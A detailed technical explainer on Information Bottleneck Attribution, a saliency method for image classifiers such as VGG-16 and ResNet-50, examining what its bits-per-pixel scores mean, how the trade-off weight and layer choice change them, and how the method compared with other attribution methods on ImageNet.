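The class doesn't appear in this formula. The bits measure how far the noisy activation's distribution departs from the one expected without seeing the photograph, whether or not the departure has anything to do with monkeys. Even an ordinary activation adds some bits when the mask is partly open, because the later layers still receive the information that it is ordinary. At $\lambda = 0.5$, they receive a value with half the usual spread. A rare activation adds more bits because it also shifts the centre of the distribution.

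The class affects the result only through the cross-entropy, which makes it worthwhile to let some activations through despite the information penalty. But the number of bits doesn't rank activations by how strongly they support the class. If two activations receive the same proportion of noise and are equally useful to the classifier, the one with the rarer value gets more bits.

As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the information penalty grows without limit because a noiseless continuous signal carries infinite information. Near $\lambda = 0$, the penalty rises very slowly, roughly with the square of $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.015 bits for an average activation, which even a small benefit to the classifier can outweigh. Irrelevant areas will therefore probably have low scores rather than exact zeros.

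Dividing by $\sigma$ can produce very large information values for features that hardly ever vary. If a feature's standard deviation is 0.001 and its value lies 0.02 above the mean, then $z$ is 20, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ this activation contributes about 73 bits. *IBA.pytorch* therefore enforces a minimum standard deviation of 0.01 by default. This lowers $z$ to 2 and the contribution to 1.18 bits, so the reported information for nearly constant features depends heavily on this setting.

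### Fitting the mask to one photograph

Schulz and colleagues offer two ways of finding $\lambda$. Their Per-Sample Bottleneck fits a separate mask to each image. To keep $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 without clipping it, they write it as $\lambda = \text{sigmoid}(\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ can take any value. Each $\alpha$ starts at 5, so each $\lambda$ starts at about 0.993 and the classifier works almost as usual. The optimisation then lowers $\lambda$ wherever the information let through helps the prediction too little to offset the penalty on it.

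The optimisation runs for only 10 steps of Adam, a standard optimiser, with a learning rate of 1. Adam scales each step by the size of recent gradients, so an $\alpha$ moves by roughly 1 per step. Ten steps in the same direction take it from 5 to about −5, where $\lambda$ is 0.007 and almost no information from the activation gets through. But $\lambda$ is a sigmoid of $\alpha$ and never reaches 0, so no location gets a score of exactly zero.

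A single random draw of noise could be misleading, so each step uses 10 copies of the photograph with the same mask but different noise. One map takes 100 runs of the classifier, an amount of computation that Schulz and colleagues compare to SmoothGrad's. Two maps of the same photograph can differ slightly because the noise differs each time.

Without further measures, the fitted mask can develop a grid pattern because some layers skip part of their input. A 1 × 1 filter that moves in steps of two, for example, reads only one location in four. Closing the mask at the skipped locations reduces the number of bits without changing that filter's output, so the optimisation produces a grid that reflects the network's architecture rather than the image. Schulz and colleagues show this with a mask in an early block of ResNet-50.

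Their remedy is to blur the mask with a Gaussian kernel:

$$\lambda = \text{blur}(\sigma_s, \text{sigmoid}(\alpha))$$

The width $\sigma_s$ is 1 grid location in the recommended settings. Blurring $\lambda$ during the optimisation averages the gradients of neighbouring locations, so the $\lambda$ of a skipped location rises and falls with those around it. Blurring the finished map would only hide the grid. Blurring $\lambda$ also removes fine detail from the mask. If $\lambda$ were 1 at one location and 0 at all the others, blurring would reduce the 1 to about 0.16. Since a location on the 28 × 28 grid is 8 pixels wide, IBA can't isolate a feature of a few pixels.

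The per-sample version needs no training data beyond the images used to estimate means and standard deviations, and it can explain any class. To find what supports "tree" in the monkey photograph, one puts that class into the cross-entropy and fits a new mask. The method is weaker on photographs with several similar objects. If one monkey's face is enough for a confident prediction, the information penalty tends to close the mask over the others, even though the unmodified classifier may respond to all of them.

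### A second network that predicts the mask

The other version, the Readout Bottleneck, trains a small network to predict the mask, so a new photograph requires no optimisation. The classifier first processes the photograph without noise. The method then collects feature maps from several depths, including the final classification layer, and resizes them to the grid of the bottleneck layer. The readout network combines them with three 1 × 1 convolutions and outputs $\lambda$ for every activation. These convolutions process each location separately, but the deep feature maps already summarise large parts of the photograph.

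During training, the classifier then processes the photograph again with the predicted noise, and the readout network is adjusted to reduce the usual loss. The classifier's weights stay fixed here too. This version adds the noise at conv2_3 in ResNet-50 and conv3_1 in VGG-16, which are earlier layers than the per-sample version uses.

The readout network must be trained on the whole ImageNet training set, over a million photographs, before it can produce maps. Each map then takes a single pass through the classifier and the small readout network, compared with 100 runs for the per-sample version. The readout version suits someone who wants maps for a very large number of images from one classifier, but the readout network must be retrained if the classifier changes. *IBA paper code*, by Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, provides downloadable weights, so only people who want to retrain the network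 need ImageNet.

Schulz and colleagues generally recommend the per-sample version, which also did better in their tests. Unlike that version, the readout version receives only the feature maps at test time, not the label, so its masks can't reveal the label the way a class-dependent method's masks can. This also means users can't request a map for a different class.

### From feature locations to bits per pixel

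Once the mask is fixed, the method uses the formula above to estimate how much information each activation passes on. It adds up these amounts across all channels at each location, which gives a 28 × 28 grid. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new points with weighted averages of their neighbours.

Enlarging the map to the size of the photograph requires dividing each location's bits among its pixels to preserve the total. A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 64 pixels for each location on a 28 × 28 grid, so copying each location's value to all of its pixels would make the map's total 64 times too high. If a location carries 192 bits, each of its pixels should show 192/64 = 3 bits.

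According to the *IBA.pytorch* documentation, the function `to_saliency_map` converts a layer's values in nats into an image-sized map in bits, but the division by 64 isn't mentioned. The published numbers strongly suggest that Schulz and colleagues do divide. They label their maps' colour scales in bits per input pixel and report an average information loss of 0.098 per activation in ResNet-50 at the recommended setting. If that is in nats, 512 channels add up to about 72 bits per location. Dividing by 64 gives an average of about 1.1 bits per pixel, which fits the monkey map's maximum of 3, whereas 72 would be far above it. The monkey map comes from VGG-16, but the grid and the number of channels are the same.

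Three bits per pixel thus corresponds to about 192 bits at a location, or 0.375 bits for each of its 512 channels. That is less than the method counts for an activation exactly equal to the average when its mask is half open. The total is large because there are many channels, although each is quite noisy.

The bits assigned to a pixel also don't describe that pixel's own colour. An activation in conv4_1 of VGG-16 depends on a 60 × 60 pixel area, while the map assigns its bits to the 8 × 8 pixels at the corresponding position, with some smoothing between neighbours. Schulz and colleagues rely on the fact that convolutional networks roughly preserve positions. This is reasonable for showing which part of a photograph matters, but a sharp boundary in the map could easily be off by a few dozen pixels.

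### How the trade-off weight changes the bits

$\mathcal{L}_I$ sums an information term over several hundred thousand activations, so it is much larger than the cross-entropy. Schulz and colleagues therefore express $\beta$ relative to the number of activations, $k$, and recommend $10/k$. The default of 10 in *IBA.pytorch* is equivalent because the code applies it to the average instead of the sum.

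With $k = 401{,}408$, each nat adds 0.000025 to the loss. Noise that raises the cross-entropy by 0.1, for example by lowering the probability of "monkey" from 95% to 86%, therefore reduces the total loss if it removes more than about 4,000 nats across the whole layer.

For ResNet-50, Schulz and colleagues report the information loss and accuracy after fitting at several values of $\beta$. The third column below converts their average information loss per activation to bits per pixel, assuming it is in nats. Without noise, the classifier is 76.0% accurate.

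| β | Average cost per activation (per-sample) | Average bits per pixel (per-sample) | Accuracy, per-sample | Accuracy, readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01/k | 3.174 | 37 | 100% | 76.1% |
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 6.1 | 96.3% | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 2.9 | 100% | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 1.1 | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 0.2 | 42.7% | 30.2% |

The converted figures could be off by a factor of about two. For a mask at its starting value, the closed-form formula gives an average of 5 nats per activation, but Schulz and colleagues report 2.5 and don't explain the difference. The ratios between the rows are more reliable, unless the cause of the discrepancy affects open and closed masks differently.

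As $\beta$ rises from $0.1/k$ to $10/k$, the average information falls by a factor of more than five, while the classifier still gets nearly every photograph right. The classifier and the task are the same in each row, and only $\beta$, the weight on the information term, differs. A region therefore has no single number of bits for the classifier, and a figure of 3 bits per pixel means little to a reader who doesn't know $\beta$. Schulz and colleagues say that the unit allows comparisons between models, inputs and regions. Regions within one map can be compared directly, but comparing two maps requires at least the same $\beta$ and comparable layers.

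At $\beta = 100/k$ the mask starts to remove evidence that the classifier needs. In the ResNet-50 examples, at $1000/k$ and above, no information gets through, the map is uniform, and the probability of the correct class drops to 0. Lowering $\beta$ from $1/k$ to $0.1/k$ changes how the map looks very little, although more information passes. At $0.01/k$ the average information penalty ends up above its starting value of 2.5, so the optimisation opened the mask further than at the start.

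They chose $10/k$, the learning rate, the number of steps and the amount of blurring by searching for the settings that did best on a degradation test, which resembles Deletion but removes square tiles instead of single pixels. The result depends only on the order of the tiles, so doubling every score wouldn't change it. The search can therefore find a $\beta$ that gives a good ranking of regions, but it doesn't test whether the number of bits at that $\beta$ is correct.

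Accuracy after fitting is also much higher than the original 76.0%, at least up to $10/k$. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to the removal of negative evidence, meaning features that support other classes. If the classifier confuses a husky with a wolf, the mask can block the features that suggest "wolf". But the optimisation is given the class to favour, and Jethani and colleagues showed that a method with this information can exceed the accuracy on the full input just by selecting which features to keep.

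The readout results support the same conclusion. The readout network isn't given the label of a new photograph, and its accuracy never rises above 76.1%. The comparison isn't perfect, since the two versions use different layers and the readout network may be worse at finding good masks. Still, the 98.4% is not evidence that the noise makes the classifier better at recognising objects.

### How the choice of layer changes the map

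Deeper layers have coarser grids. In a 14 × 14 grid, each location covers 256 pixels, and enlarging the map blurs it more. Schulz and colleagues therefore avoided the last layers, even though these are closer to the prediction.

Moving the noise to an earlier layer gives a finer grid but doesn't necessarily produce a better map. *InputIBA*, the project page of a 2021 extension of the method, shows IBA maps for layers of VGG-16 from conv4_1 back to conv1_1. At conv4_1, the map is blurry and assigns information to a trash can and other areas that the page describes as irrelevant. Towards conv1_1, the information spreads out evenly. The page attributes the blur to enlarging the map and the misplaced information to the way IBA combines the channels. These examples were chosen to motivate a new method, but the even spread suggests that moving the noise closer to the pixels isn't enough to produce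 a sharp map.

The number of bits also depends on the layer. In VGG-16, conv1_1 has 64 channels at each of the 224 × 224 pixels, or about 3.2 million activations, eight times as many as conv4_1. With $\beta$ set to $10/k$, each nat therefore adds one eighth as much to the loss at conv1_1 as at conv4_1. If the average information per activation were the same in both layers, the map from conv1_1 would show eight times as many bits per pixel, because it has 64 activations per pixel and conv4_1 has only 8. Using the same multiple of $1/k$ keeps the balance between the average information per activation and the cross-entropy, but it doesn't make bits per pixel comparable between layers.

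*Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (2025) objects that a map from one layer neglects evidence distributed across the others. This is only partly true of a network like VGG-16, where everything the prediction uses has to pass through conv4_1 and no evidence can bypass the noise added there. But the network may combine that evidence differently at each depth, and a map from conv4_1 shows only how it is arranged at that layer.

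## What IBA's bits guarantee and what they do not

Schulz and colleagues word their maps' guarantee in several ways, and only the most careful version follows from the method. In that version, if $\mathcal{L}_I$ is zero for an area, the network doesn't need information from that area for its prediction, though it might still use that information when there is no noise. Elsewhere in the paper they write that areas with zero bits are not used at all, and in the abstract they extend the guarantee to regions that score close to zero.

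### A score of exactly zero

IBA assigns an activation zero bits only when $\lambda = 0$, which means noise replaces it completely. If the classifier still recognises the monkeys, it does so without that activation. This argument doesn't depend on how well the Gaussian $Q$ fits the data, because the noise has exactly the distribution $Q$.

The guarantee holds only if the classifier still succeeds with the noise in place. When $\beta$ is so large that no information gets through, every location scores zero, and the probability of the correct class also falls to zero. That map doesn't show that the whole photograph was unnecessary. Schulz and colleagues print the probability of the correct class beside their example maps for different values of $\beta$, and readers need this number to interpret the dark areas of any IBA map.

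A region that is not necessary for the prediction may also still be able to change it. The test replaces the tree with noise typical of that layer. If someone pasted a zebra over the tree instead, the classifier might well predict "zebra".

In practice no location scores exactly zero, since $\lambda$ comes from a sigmoid. Suppose every channel at one location has $\lambda = 0.1$. With typical activations, IBA assigns that location about 11 bits, or 0.18 bits per pixel, which would look dark on a colour scale that runs to 3. If the channels were independent and Gaussian, the true information would be 4.5 bits. Three such locations could carry 13.6 bits, more than the 10 bits needed to identify one of 1,000 classes. The classifier may not be able to extract the class from such a noisy signal, but the low score alone doesn't rule it out.

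Small scores also add up, so a region of 6,400 pixels that averages 0.01 bits per pixel totals 64 bits. To keep the total below 1 bit, the average would have to be under about 0.00016 bits per pixel. It's simpler to set $\lambda$ to exactly zero in the region, run the classifier again and check whether the prediction stays the same.

The guarantee doesn't cover areas with high scores. The optimisation stops after ten steps, whether or not the mask has settled, so an area can keep some bits that the classifier doesn't need. Elflein's review of the method, *Why did my Neural Network do that?*, adds that a poorly fitting $Q$ can give irrelevant regions a high score. This can only happen where the mask is at least partly open, so Elflein is right that the guarantee for areas with a score of zero still holds.

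### Features and pixels

IBA adds noise to activations but shows the result as a map over pixels. An activation in conv4_1 of VGG-16 depends on a 60 × 60 area of the photograph, but the map assigns its bits to only 8 × 8 pixels. Neighbouring locations are 8 pixels apart, so each pixel affects seven or eight locations along each axis, or about 56 in all. If noise blocks one of these locations, the pixel's information can still pass through the others.

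If a branch lies 20 pixels from a monkey's face, the locations over the branch may score zero while open locations over the face still receive information about it. To cut off a pixel completely, the mask has to be closed at every location within about 30 pixels of it. Pixels near the edge of the 60 × 60 area that feeds an activation usually influence it less than those in the middle, because they reach it by fewer paths, but the guarantee holds only if none of their information can get through.

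The guarantee therefore applies to the middle of a large dark area and becomes unreliable near its edge. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), who introduced InputIBA in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, object more generally that enlarging a feature map only approximates the information in the input. They add that the approximation is reasonable only for convolutional networks, whose feature maps preserve position.

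### When there is more evidence than the classifier needs

If an image shows two monkeys and one face is enough for a confident prediction, the optimisation may mask the other face completely. That face's score of zero is correct under the guarantee, but it does not mean that the classifier ignores the face, or that it would ignore it if the first were missing.

IBA has an advantage over occlusion here. Covering one face at a time barely changes the prediction in either case, so occlusion can give both faces a score near zero. IBA adds noise to all the low-scoring areas at once. If the prediction holds, the classifier can make it without any of those areas, and at least one face has to stay visible.

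The guarantee that areas scored zero are unnecessary for the prediction holds only within a single map, and maps of the same photograph can differ slightly between runs. For a photograph of two faces, one run might give the left face a score of zero and another might give the right face zero. Both maps could be correct, but removing both faces could still ruin the prediction.

The same problem affects the most common reason for making a saliency map, which is to check whether a classifier relies on the wrong cue, such as recognising trains by their rails. A map that is bright on the locomotive and dark on the rails shows that the classifier can recognise this train without the rails. The rails may still have influenced the prediction, and the classifier might still call an empty track a train. A map that is bright on the rails and dark on the locomotive is more informative, because it shows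 that the rails and whatever else stayed visible were enough for the answer "train".

### Three quantities measured in bits

A value of 3 bits on the monkey's face does not mean that the face provides 3 bits of evidence for "monkey". We can distinguish the three quantities involved using a single activation. Suppose its values over all photographs are Gaussian and the mask is fixed at $\lambda = 0.5$.

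| Quantity | Value in bits |
|---|---|
| Mutual information between the activation and its noisy version | 0.50 |
| IBA cost, averaged over all photographs | 0.64 |
| IBA cost for one photograph, activation at its mean | 0.46 |
| IBA cost for one photograph, activation two standard deviations from its mean | 1.18 |
| Information about the label, if the label is whether the activation is above its mean | 0.28 |
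| Information about the label, if the label is unrelated to the activation | 0 |

Mutual information is an average over the whole collection, whereas the map shows IBA's value in bits for one photograph. That value varies from image to image even when the mask doesn't. Alemi and colleagues try to maximise the information about the label, $I[Y;Z]$, which in this example can range from 0 to at least 0.28 bits without changing the other rows. In IBA, this information affects the cross-entropy, which helps determine the mask, but the map doesn't display it.

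A value of 3 bits per pixel on a monkey's face means that the noise left enough of the signal there for its distribution to differ from the expected one by that amount. The optimisation kept that much because removing it would have raised the cross-entropy by more than it lowered the information penalty, although ten steps may be too few to establish this.

### How loose the bound is

In the Gaussian example, the average cost is 0.64 bits although the true information is 0.50, because $Z$ has only half of the activation's original variance at $\lambda = 0.5$ and $Q$ has all of it. The gap is the KL divergence between these two Gaussians:

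$$D_{KL}\big[\mathcal{N}(0, 0.5)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, 1)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.5 - 1 - \ln 0.5\right) = 0.097\ \text{nats} = 0.14\ \text{bits}$$

This follows the derivation in the paper's appendix. The equation in the main text has $P$ and $Q$ in the opposite order, which would give 0.22 bits.

The size of the gap depends on the mask:

| Mask value λ | True information (bits) | Average IBA cost (bits) | Ratio |
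|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.022 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 3.18 | 3.19 | 1.004 |

The absolute gap is largest at $\lambda = 0.5$, but the ratio is largest where the mask is nearly closed, approaching 3 as $\lambda$ approaches zero. The darkest parts of a map therefore overstate the information by the largest factor.

In the brightest part of the monkey map, 3 bits per pixel is 0.375 bits per channel. If all 512 channels had typical activations and shared one mask value, the mask value would be about 0.39 and the true information would be about 2 bits per pixel, still assuming that the channels are independent.

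The bound also holds only on average. For a single photograph, the exact counterpart of the IBA cost is the divergence of $P(Z|R)$ from the true $P(Z)$, and it can be larger than the IBA cost. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the figures are:

| Distance from the mean (standard deviations) | IBA cost (bits) | Exact divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.58 |

IBA's figure equals the true one when an activation is about 1.33 standard deviations from the mean. About 18% of Gaussian activations lie farther out, and for these IBA's figure is too low, because the true distribution is narrower than $Q$ and makes unusual values more surprising. Schulz and colleagues describe their scores as an upper bound on the information that each region provides. This bound holds on average over photographs, but in a single photograph a region can provide more information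 than its score.

### Correlated features

$Q$ also treats all the activations as independent. To see how much difference this can make, suppose that all 512 channels at one location are copies of each other, each with its own noise at $\lambda = 0.5$. IBA adds up 512 separate costs and reports about 327 bits. But there is only one underlying value, and the copies merely allow the later layers to average out the noise. With $n$ copies, the true information is

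$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + n)\ \text{bits}$$

This is 0.5 bits for one copy, 0.79 for two, and 4.5 for 512. The reported figure is more than 70 times too high.

Real channels share some but not all of their information, so the true overcount lies between this extreme and the modest gap in the previous example. Schulz and colleagues don't say how large it is. Elflein considers independence a strong assumption for convolutional filters that move in small steps, and the geometry supports this. Two neighbouring locations in conv4_1 each depend on 60 pixel columns and share 52 of them, so their activations will often contain much of the same information.

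Adding up the bits over a region repeatedly counts the information that neighboring locations share. A face totaling 5,000 bits may provide fewer than 5,000 distinct bits, because its two halves, with 2,500 bits each, may largely repeat one another.

The overcount also affects which features IBA keeps, because the optimisation uses the inflated figure as its penalty. Zhang and colleagues argue that the Gaussian approximation gets worse closer to the input, so the optimisation adds more noise in early layers. This would explain why the IBA maps on their project page spread out evenly as the bottleneck moves towards conv1_1. Zhang and colleagues don't measure the true information in these layers, so the maps are consistent with their explanation but don't prove it. InputIBA replaces the approximation with one derived from a deeper layer, and some later methods use diffusion models to compute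 information from denoising error.

### 57,000 bits for a ten-bit label

The published ResNet-50 results show how much information about features can differ from information about the label. At the recommended $\beta = 10/k$, the information term averages 0.098 per activation. The layer has 28 × 28 × 512 = 401,408 activations, so if the term is in nats, the total is about 39,000 nats, or 57,000 bits, per photograph. The label is one of 1,000 classes, so its entropy is at most $\log_2 1000$, or just under 10 bits.

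At $\beta = 100/k$, the total is still about 11,000 bits, over a thousand times the entropy of the label, yet accuracy falls to 42.7%.

Both figures can be right. Ten bits are enough to send the name of the class to someone who has the list of classes. The later layers of ResNet-50 can't use such a message, because they compute the class from activations that describe edges, textures and parts of objects. A description good enough for that computation also conveys the monkey's pose, the direction of the light and many other details that don't affect the label. 57,000 bits is about 7 kilobytes, roughly the size of a small compressed photograph. Even the networks that Alemi and colleagues trained with a bottleneck from the start did best with many more bits than the label required, and IBA has to work with a network whose weights are already fixed.

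The overcount explains part of the total as well, since correlated activations can inflate it many times over.

The number of bits also depends on $\beta$. Multiplying the total information term by $10/k$ gives a penalty of only 0.98. Blocking everything would remove this penalty, but a classifier with no information about the photograph has an average cross-entropy of at least $\ln 1000$, or 6.9. Once the penalty is below 1, removing more bits reduces the loss very little, even if tens of thousands remain. The optimisation doesn't search for the fewest bits needed to identify a monkey, so 57,000 is not an estimate of that number.

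### Whose decision the map explains

Accuracy rises from 76.0% to 98.4% at the recommended setting, which may be partly due to the label used to fit the mask. This rise also raises a question about what the map explains.

The increase of 22.4 percentage points means that for at least 22 of every 100 photographs, the original classifier was wrong and the classifier with noise is right. For these photographs, a map fitted to the correct label shows which features would support the right answer if noise suppressed the rest, but it doesn't explain why the original classifier made its mistake.

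Fitting the mask to the predicted class avoids this, but the noise still changes that class's probability. Schulz and colleagues report that the target's probability is usually close to 1 after the optimisation. If the classifier gave "husky" only 60% because the snow suggested "wolf", the optimisation can raise this to 99% by covering the snow with noise. The snow then scores close to zero, even though it had a large effect on the original probability.

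An area can be dark because it had no influence or because it counted against the chosen class. IBA's bits have no sign, so the map doesn't distinguish between the two. A second map for a competing class, such as "wolf", may bring out evidence against the chosen class, such as snow, and is probably worth making when a prediction is uncertain. IBA finds a set of features sufficient for a given answer, but the original decision also depended on the features that the noise removed.

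### A factor of two in the published table

The total of 57,000 bits is also subject to the discrepancy mentioned in the previous section, between the closed-form cost of the starting mask and the published one. Averaged over typical activations, the closed-form cost simplifies to

$$-\ln(1-\lambda) - \lambda(1-\lambda)\ \text{nats}$$

At the starting value of $\lambda = 0.9933$, this is 5.007 − 0.007 = 5.000 nats. The paper's table gives half that, 2.500, for both the per-sample and the readout version.

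The documentation of *IBA.pytorch* states that the layer's values are in nats, and converting to bits would raise the figure to 7.2, so a difference in units isn't the explanation. There is also no sign of a different starting point, since the documentation gives the same initial $\alpha$ of 5 as the paper.

A different noise variance would account for it. The equation $Z = \lambda R + (1-\lambda)\epsilon$ multiplies the noise by $1-\lambda$, so its variance is $(1-\lambda)^2\sigma^2$. Zhang and colleagues use the same expression for the noise in InputIBA. If a calculation used $1-\lambda$ without the square, the average cost would be

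$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\ln(1-\lambda) - \lambda(1-\lambda)\right]\ \text{nats}$$

This is half the correct value for every $\lambda$, and at the starting value it is 2.500, matching the table to all three decimals. The match doesn't establish that a different variance is the cause, because a stray factor of ½ anywhere else in the calculation would also give 2.500. Schulz and colleagues don't mention a different variance, and the library's documentation doesn't specify one.

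A user could check the library by averaging the output of its `capacity` function before the mask has changed. An average near 5 would agree with the equation, and one near 2.5 would reproduce the discrepancy. The result would apply only to the library, because Schulz and colleagues released the code for the paper's experiments separately.

If the whole table is too low by a factor of two, the total at $\beta = 10/k$ is about 114,000 bits instead of 57,000, which hardly changes the comparison with a ten-bit label. The error would matter more for the bound. If the network received the noise described in the equation and only the cost was too low, the published figures would not be a guaranteed upper bound, even on average. At $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, half of the average cost is 0.32 bits, which is less than the true information of 0.50 bits for an independent Gaussian activation. Correlations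 between activations might well push the published figures above the true information anyway, but the mathematics would no longer guarantee this.

### Which comparisons the unit supports

Schulz and colleagues claim that bits allow comparisons within a single map and between networks. These comparisons need different assumptions, and the case for comparisons within a single map is much stronger.

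All locations in one map share the same layer, $\beta$ and optimisation. The same 512 filters run at every location, so the overcount from correlated channels is likely to be similar across the map, although it can vary with which channels the mask keeps open. If one region has 3 bits per pixel and another has 0.3, we can reasonably conclude that considerably more of the signal gets through in the first. But the first region isn't necessarily ten times as important to the prediction, because unusual activations take more bits than ordinary ones and the relative overcount is larger where the mask is nearly closed.

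Maps of two photographs are comparable only if they use the same network, layer and $\beta$, and the same means and standard deviations for the noise. The probability of the target class after fitting should also be similar, since a photograph can have few bits because the noise has destroyed its evidence. Even then, the numbers depend partly on how unusual the photographs are. Suppose two photographs have the same mask, with $\lambda = 0.5$ everywhere, but their activations lie 1 and 1.5 standard deviations from the mean. They get 0.64 and 0.86 bits per activation, a 35% difference that has nothing to do with how much noise the classifier could tolerate. Bits are still more informative than a map rescaled to run from 0 to 1, because rescaling hides the fact that a whole map is low. If the settings match and both predictions are confident, a large difference in total bits shows that the surviving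 signals differ in size or rarity, but not which.

**Layers.** Two layers of the same network can differ in how many activations they have per pixel, how far those activations depart from a Gaussian and how strongly they are correlated. By the data-processing inequality, a later layer can't carry more information than an earlier one lets through. IBA's figures can break this rule because each is a bound that differs from the true value by an unknown amount, and because the optimisation chooses a new mask for each layer. A higher figure at conv4_1 than at conv3_1 therefore wouldn't show that information had increased, or even that more of it passed through the noise at conv4_1.

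**Models.** Bit values from VGG-16 and ResNet-50 maps are not directly comparable, even though the layers that Schulz and colleagues chose both have 401,408 activations on the same grid. The layers have different features with different correlations, which can affect IBA's values more than the true information does. If one location has 512 identical channels at $\lambda = 0.5$ and another has 512 independent Gaussian channels at $\lambda = 0.1$, the true information is about 4.5 bits in both cases, but IBA gives 327 bits for the first and 11 for the second.

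Redundancy can also vary between networks that compute the same function. If every channel in a layer has an exact duplicate, and the next layer gives each copy half of the original weight, the predictions stay the same, but IBA's total in bits doubles at the same mask values. Comparing networks at equal accuracy instead of equal $\beta$ would remove one source of error, but the totals would still depend on how each network stores its features. The share of the bits that falls on the object is safer to compare because a uniform overcount cancels out, but this share is a unitless ratio, not a number of bits.

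## How IBA compared with other saliency methods on ImageNet

IBA's bits are most useful for ranking the regions within a single map, and Schulz and colleagues tested how good that ranking is. They had no correct map to compare with, because nobody knows which parts of a photograph VGG-16 or ResNet-50 uses. So they ran four indirect tests with photographs from ImageNet, the collection of labelled images on which both networks were trained. The baselines included Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's coarse map by the fine one from Guided Backpropagation.

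### Removing tiles in both orders

The degradation test divides the image into square tiles and adds up the saliency scores in each. It then replaces the tiles one at a time with a constant value and runs the classifier after each replacement. Most Relevant First (MoRF) starts with the highest-scoring tile, and with a good map the probability of the correct class should fall quickly. Least Relevant First (LeRF) starts with the lowest-scoring tile, and with a good map the probability should stay high until few original tiles remain.

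Schulz and colleagues used both orders because a map can do well under MoRF for the wrong reason. Networks are sensitive to small changes, so replacing a tile can change the prediction even if the tile held nothing meaningful. Under LeRF, a map does well if its high-scoring tiles are enough for the classifier.

To make networks comparable, they rescale each probability $p$:

$$s = \frac{p - b}{t_1 - b}$$

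Here $t_1$ is the average probability on intact photographs and $b$ is the average on fully degraded ones. If these are 0.7 and 0.001, a probability of 0.35 becomes about 0.5. The final score is the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves. Random maps score 0, because both orders remove tiles at random. A score of 1 would require the whole prediction to depend on a single tile. Since the evidence in most photographs covers many tiles, even a perfect map would score well below 1.

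Redundant evidence also lowers the score. If a photograph shows two monkeys and the map marks only one face, MoRF removes that face first, but the classifier can still use the other. For this reason, Schwenke and Atzmueller used only LeRF in their removal tests.

The table shows results for IBA and some of the baselines, together with bounding-box scores, which measure overlap with the labelled object. Higher values are better throughout.

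| Method | ResNet-50, tiles 8×8 | ResNet-50, tiles 14×14 | ResNet-50, boxes | VGG-16, tiles 8×8 | VGG-16, tiles 14×14 | VGG-16, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.401 | 0.424 | 0.372 | 0.420 | 0.453 | 0.396 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.491 | 0.515 | 0.388 | 0.460 | 0.493 | 0.373 |
| LRP (better variant for boxes) | – | – | – | 0.462 | 0.467 | 0.441 |
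| Grad-CAM | 0.536 | 0.541 | 0.465 | 0.510 | 0.517 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.565 | 0.577 | 0.468 | 0.555 | 0.576 | 0.419 |
| IBA per-sample, β = 1/k | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.606 | 0.581 | 0.583 | 0.566 |
| IBA per-sample, β = 10/k | 0.572 | 0.571 | 0.620 | 0.582 | 0.585 | 0.593 |
| IBA per-sample, β = 100/k | 0.534 | 0.535 | 0.574 | 0.542 | 0.545 | 0.568 |
| IBA readout, β = 10/k | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.490 | 0.536 | 0.437 |

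On ResNet-50 with tiles of 8 × 8 pixels, IBA's best degradation score was 0.573 and Guided Grad-CAM's was 0.565. With 14 × 14 tiles, IBA again scored 0.573, but Guided Grad-CAM scored 0.577. This was the only column of the results table in which a baseline beat the per-sample version of IBA. On VGG-16, IBA led by 0.027 with 8 × 8 tiles and by 0.009 with 14 × 14 tiles.

The smaller tiles match IBA's grid, where each location covers 8 × 8 pixels. This doesn't seem to have helped IBA much, because its scores hardly changed with the larger tiles. Guided Grad-CAM's scores rose by 0.012 on ResNet-50 and 0.021 on VGG-16, which narrowed or reversed the gap.

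### Overlap with bounding boxes

For many ImageNet photographs, people have drawn a box around the labelled object. If the box contains $n$ pixels, the map's score is the fraction of its $n$ highest-valued pixels that lie inside the box. For example, if a box covers 10,000 pixels and 6,200 of the map's top 10,000 lie inside it, the score is 0.62. Schulz and colleagues used the 11,849 validation images whose boxes cover less than 33% of the picture. The random score of 0.167 is the average share of a photograph that a box covers.

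IBA's lead was much larger here, at 0.152 on both networks. On ResNet-50, it scored 0.620, compared with 0.468 for Guided Grad-CAM, the best baseline. On VGG-16, it scored 0.593, and the best baseline was a variant of LRP with 0.441.

Part of this margin may come from IBA's maps being smooth, with their highest scores filling compact areas. Guided Backpropagation tends to highlight edges, so its top $n$ pixels can include background edges before they fill the inside of the object. But smoothness alone isn't enough for a high score, since Grad-CAM's maps are also smooth and scored only 0.465 and 0.399.

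The box shows where the object is, but the classifier may have used other parts of the image. If a network recognises trains by their rails, a correct map highlights the rails and loses points wherever they lie outside the box. A program that located objects without running the classifier could score close to 1. The result is good evidence that IBA finds objects, but it is evidence about the classifier only to the extent that VGG-16 and ResNet-50 rely on the objects themselves. They plausibly do for most ImageNet photographs, but people especially need saliency maps in the cases where this is least certain.

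### Predicting the effect of random masks

Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a test called Sensitivity-n, which doesn't remove pixels in order of their score. It picks a random set $T$ of $n$ pixels, sets them to zero and compares their total score with the drop in the network's output. After many random sets, it computes the correlation

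$$\text{corr}\Big(\sum_{i\in T} R_i,\; S_c(x) - S_c(x_{T=0})\Big)$$

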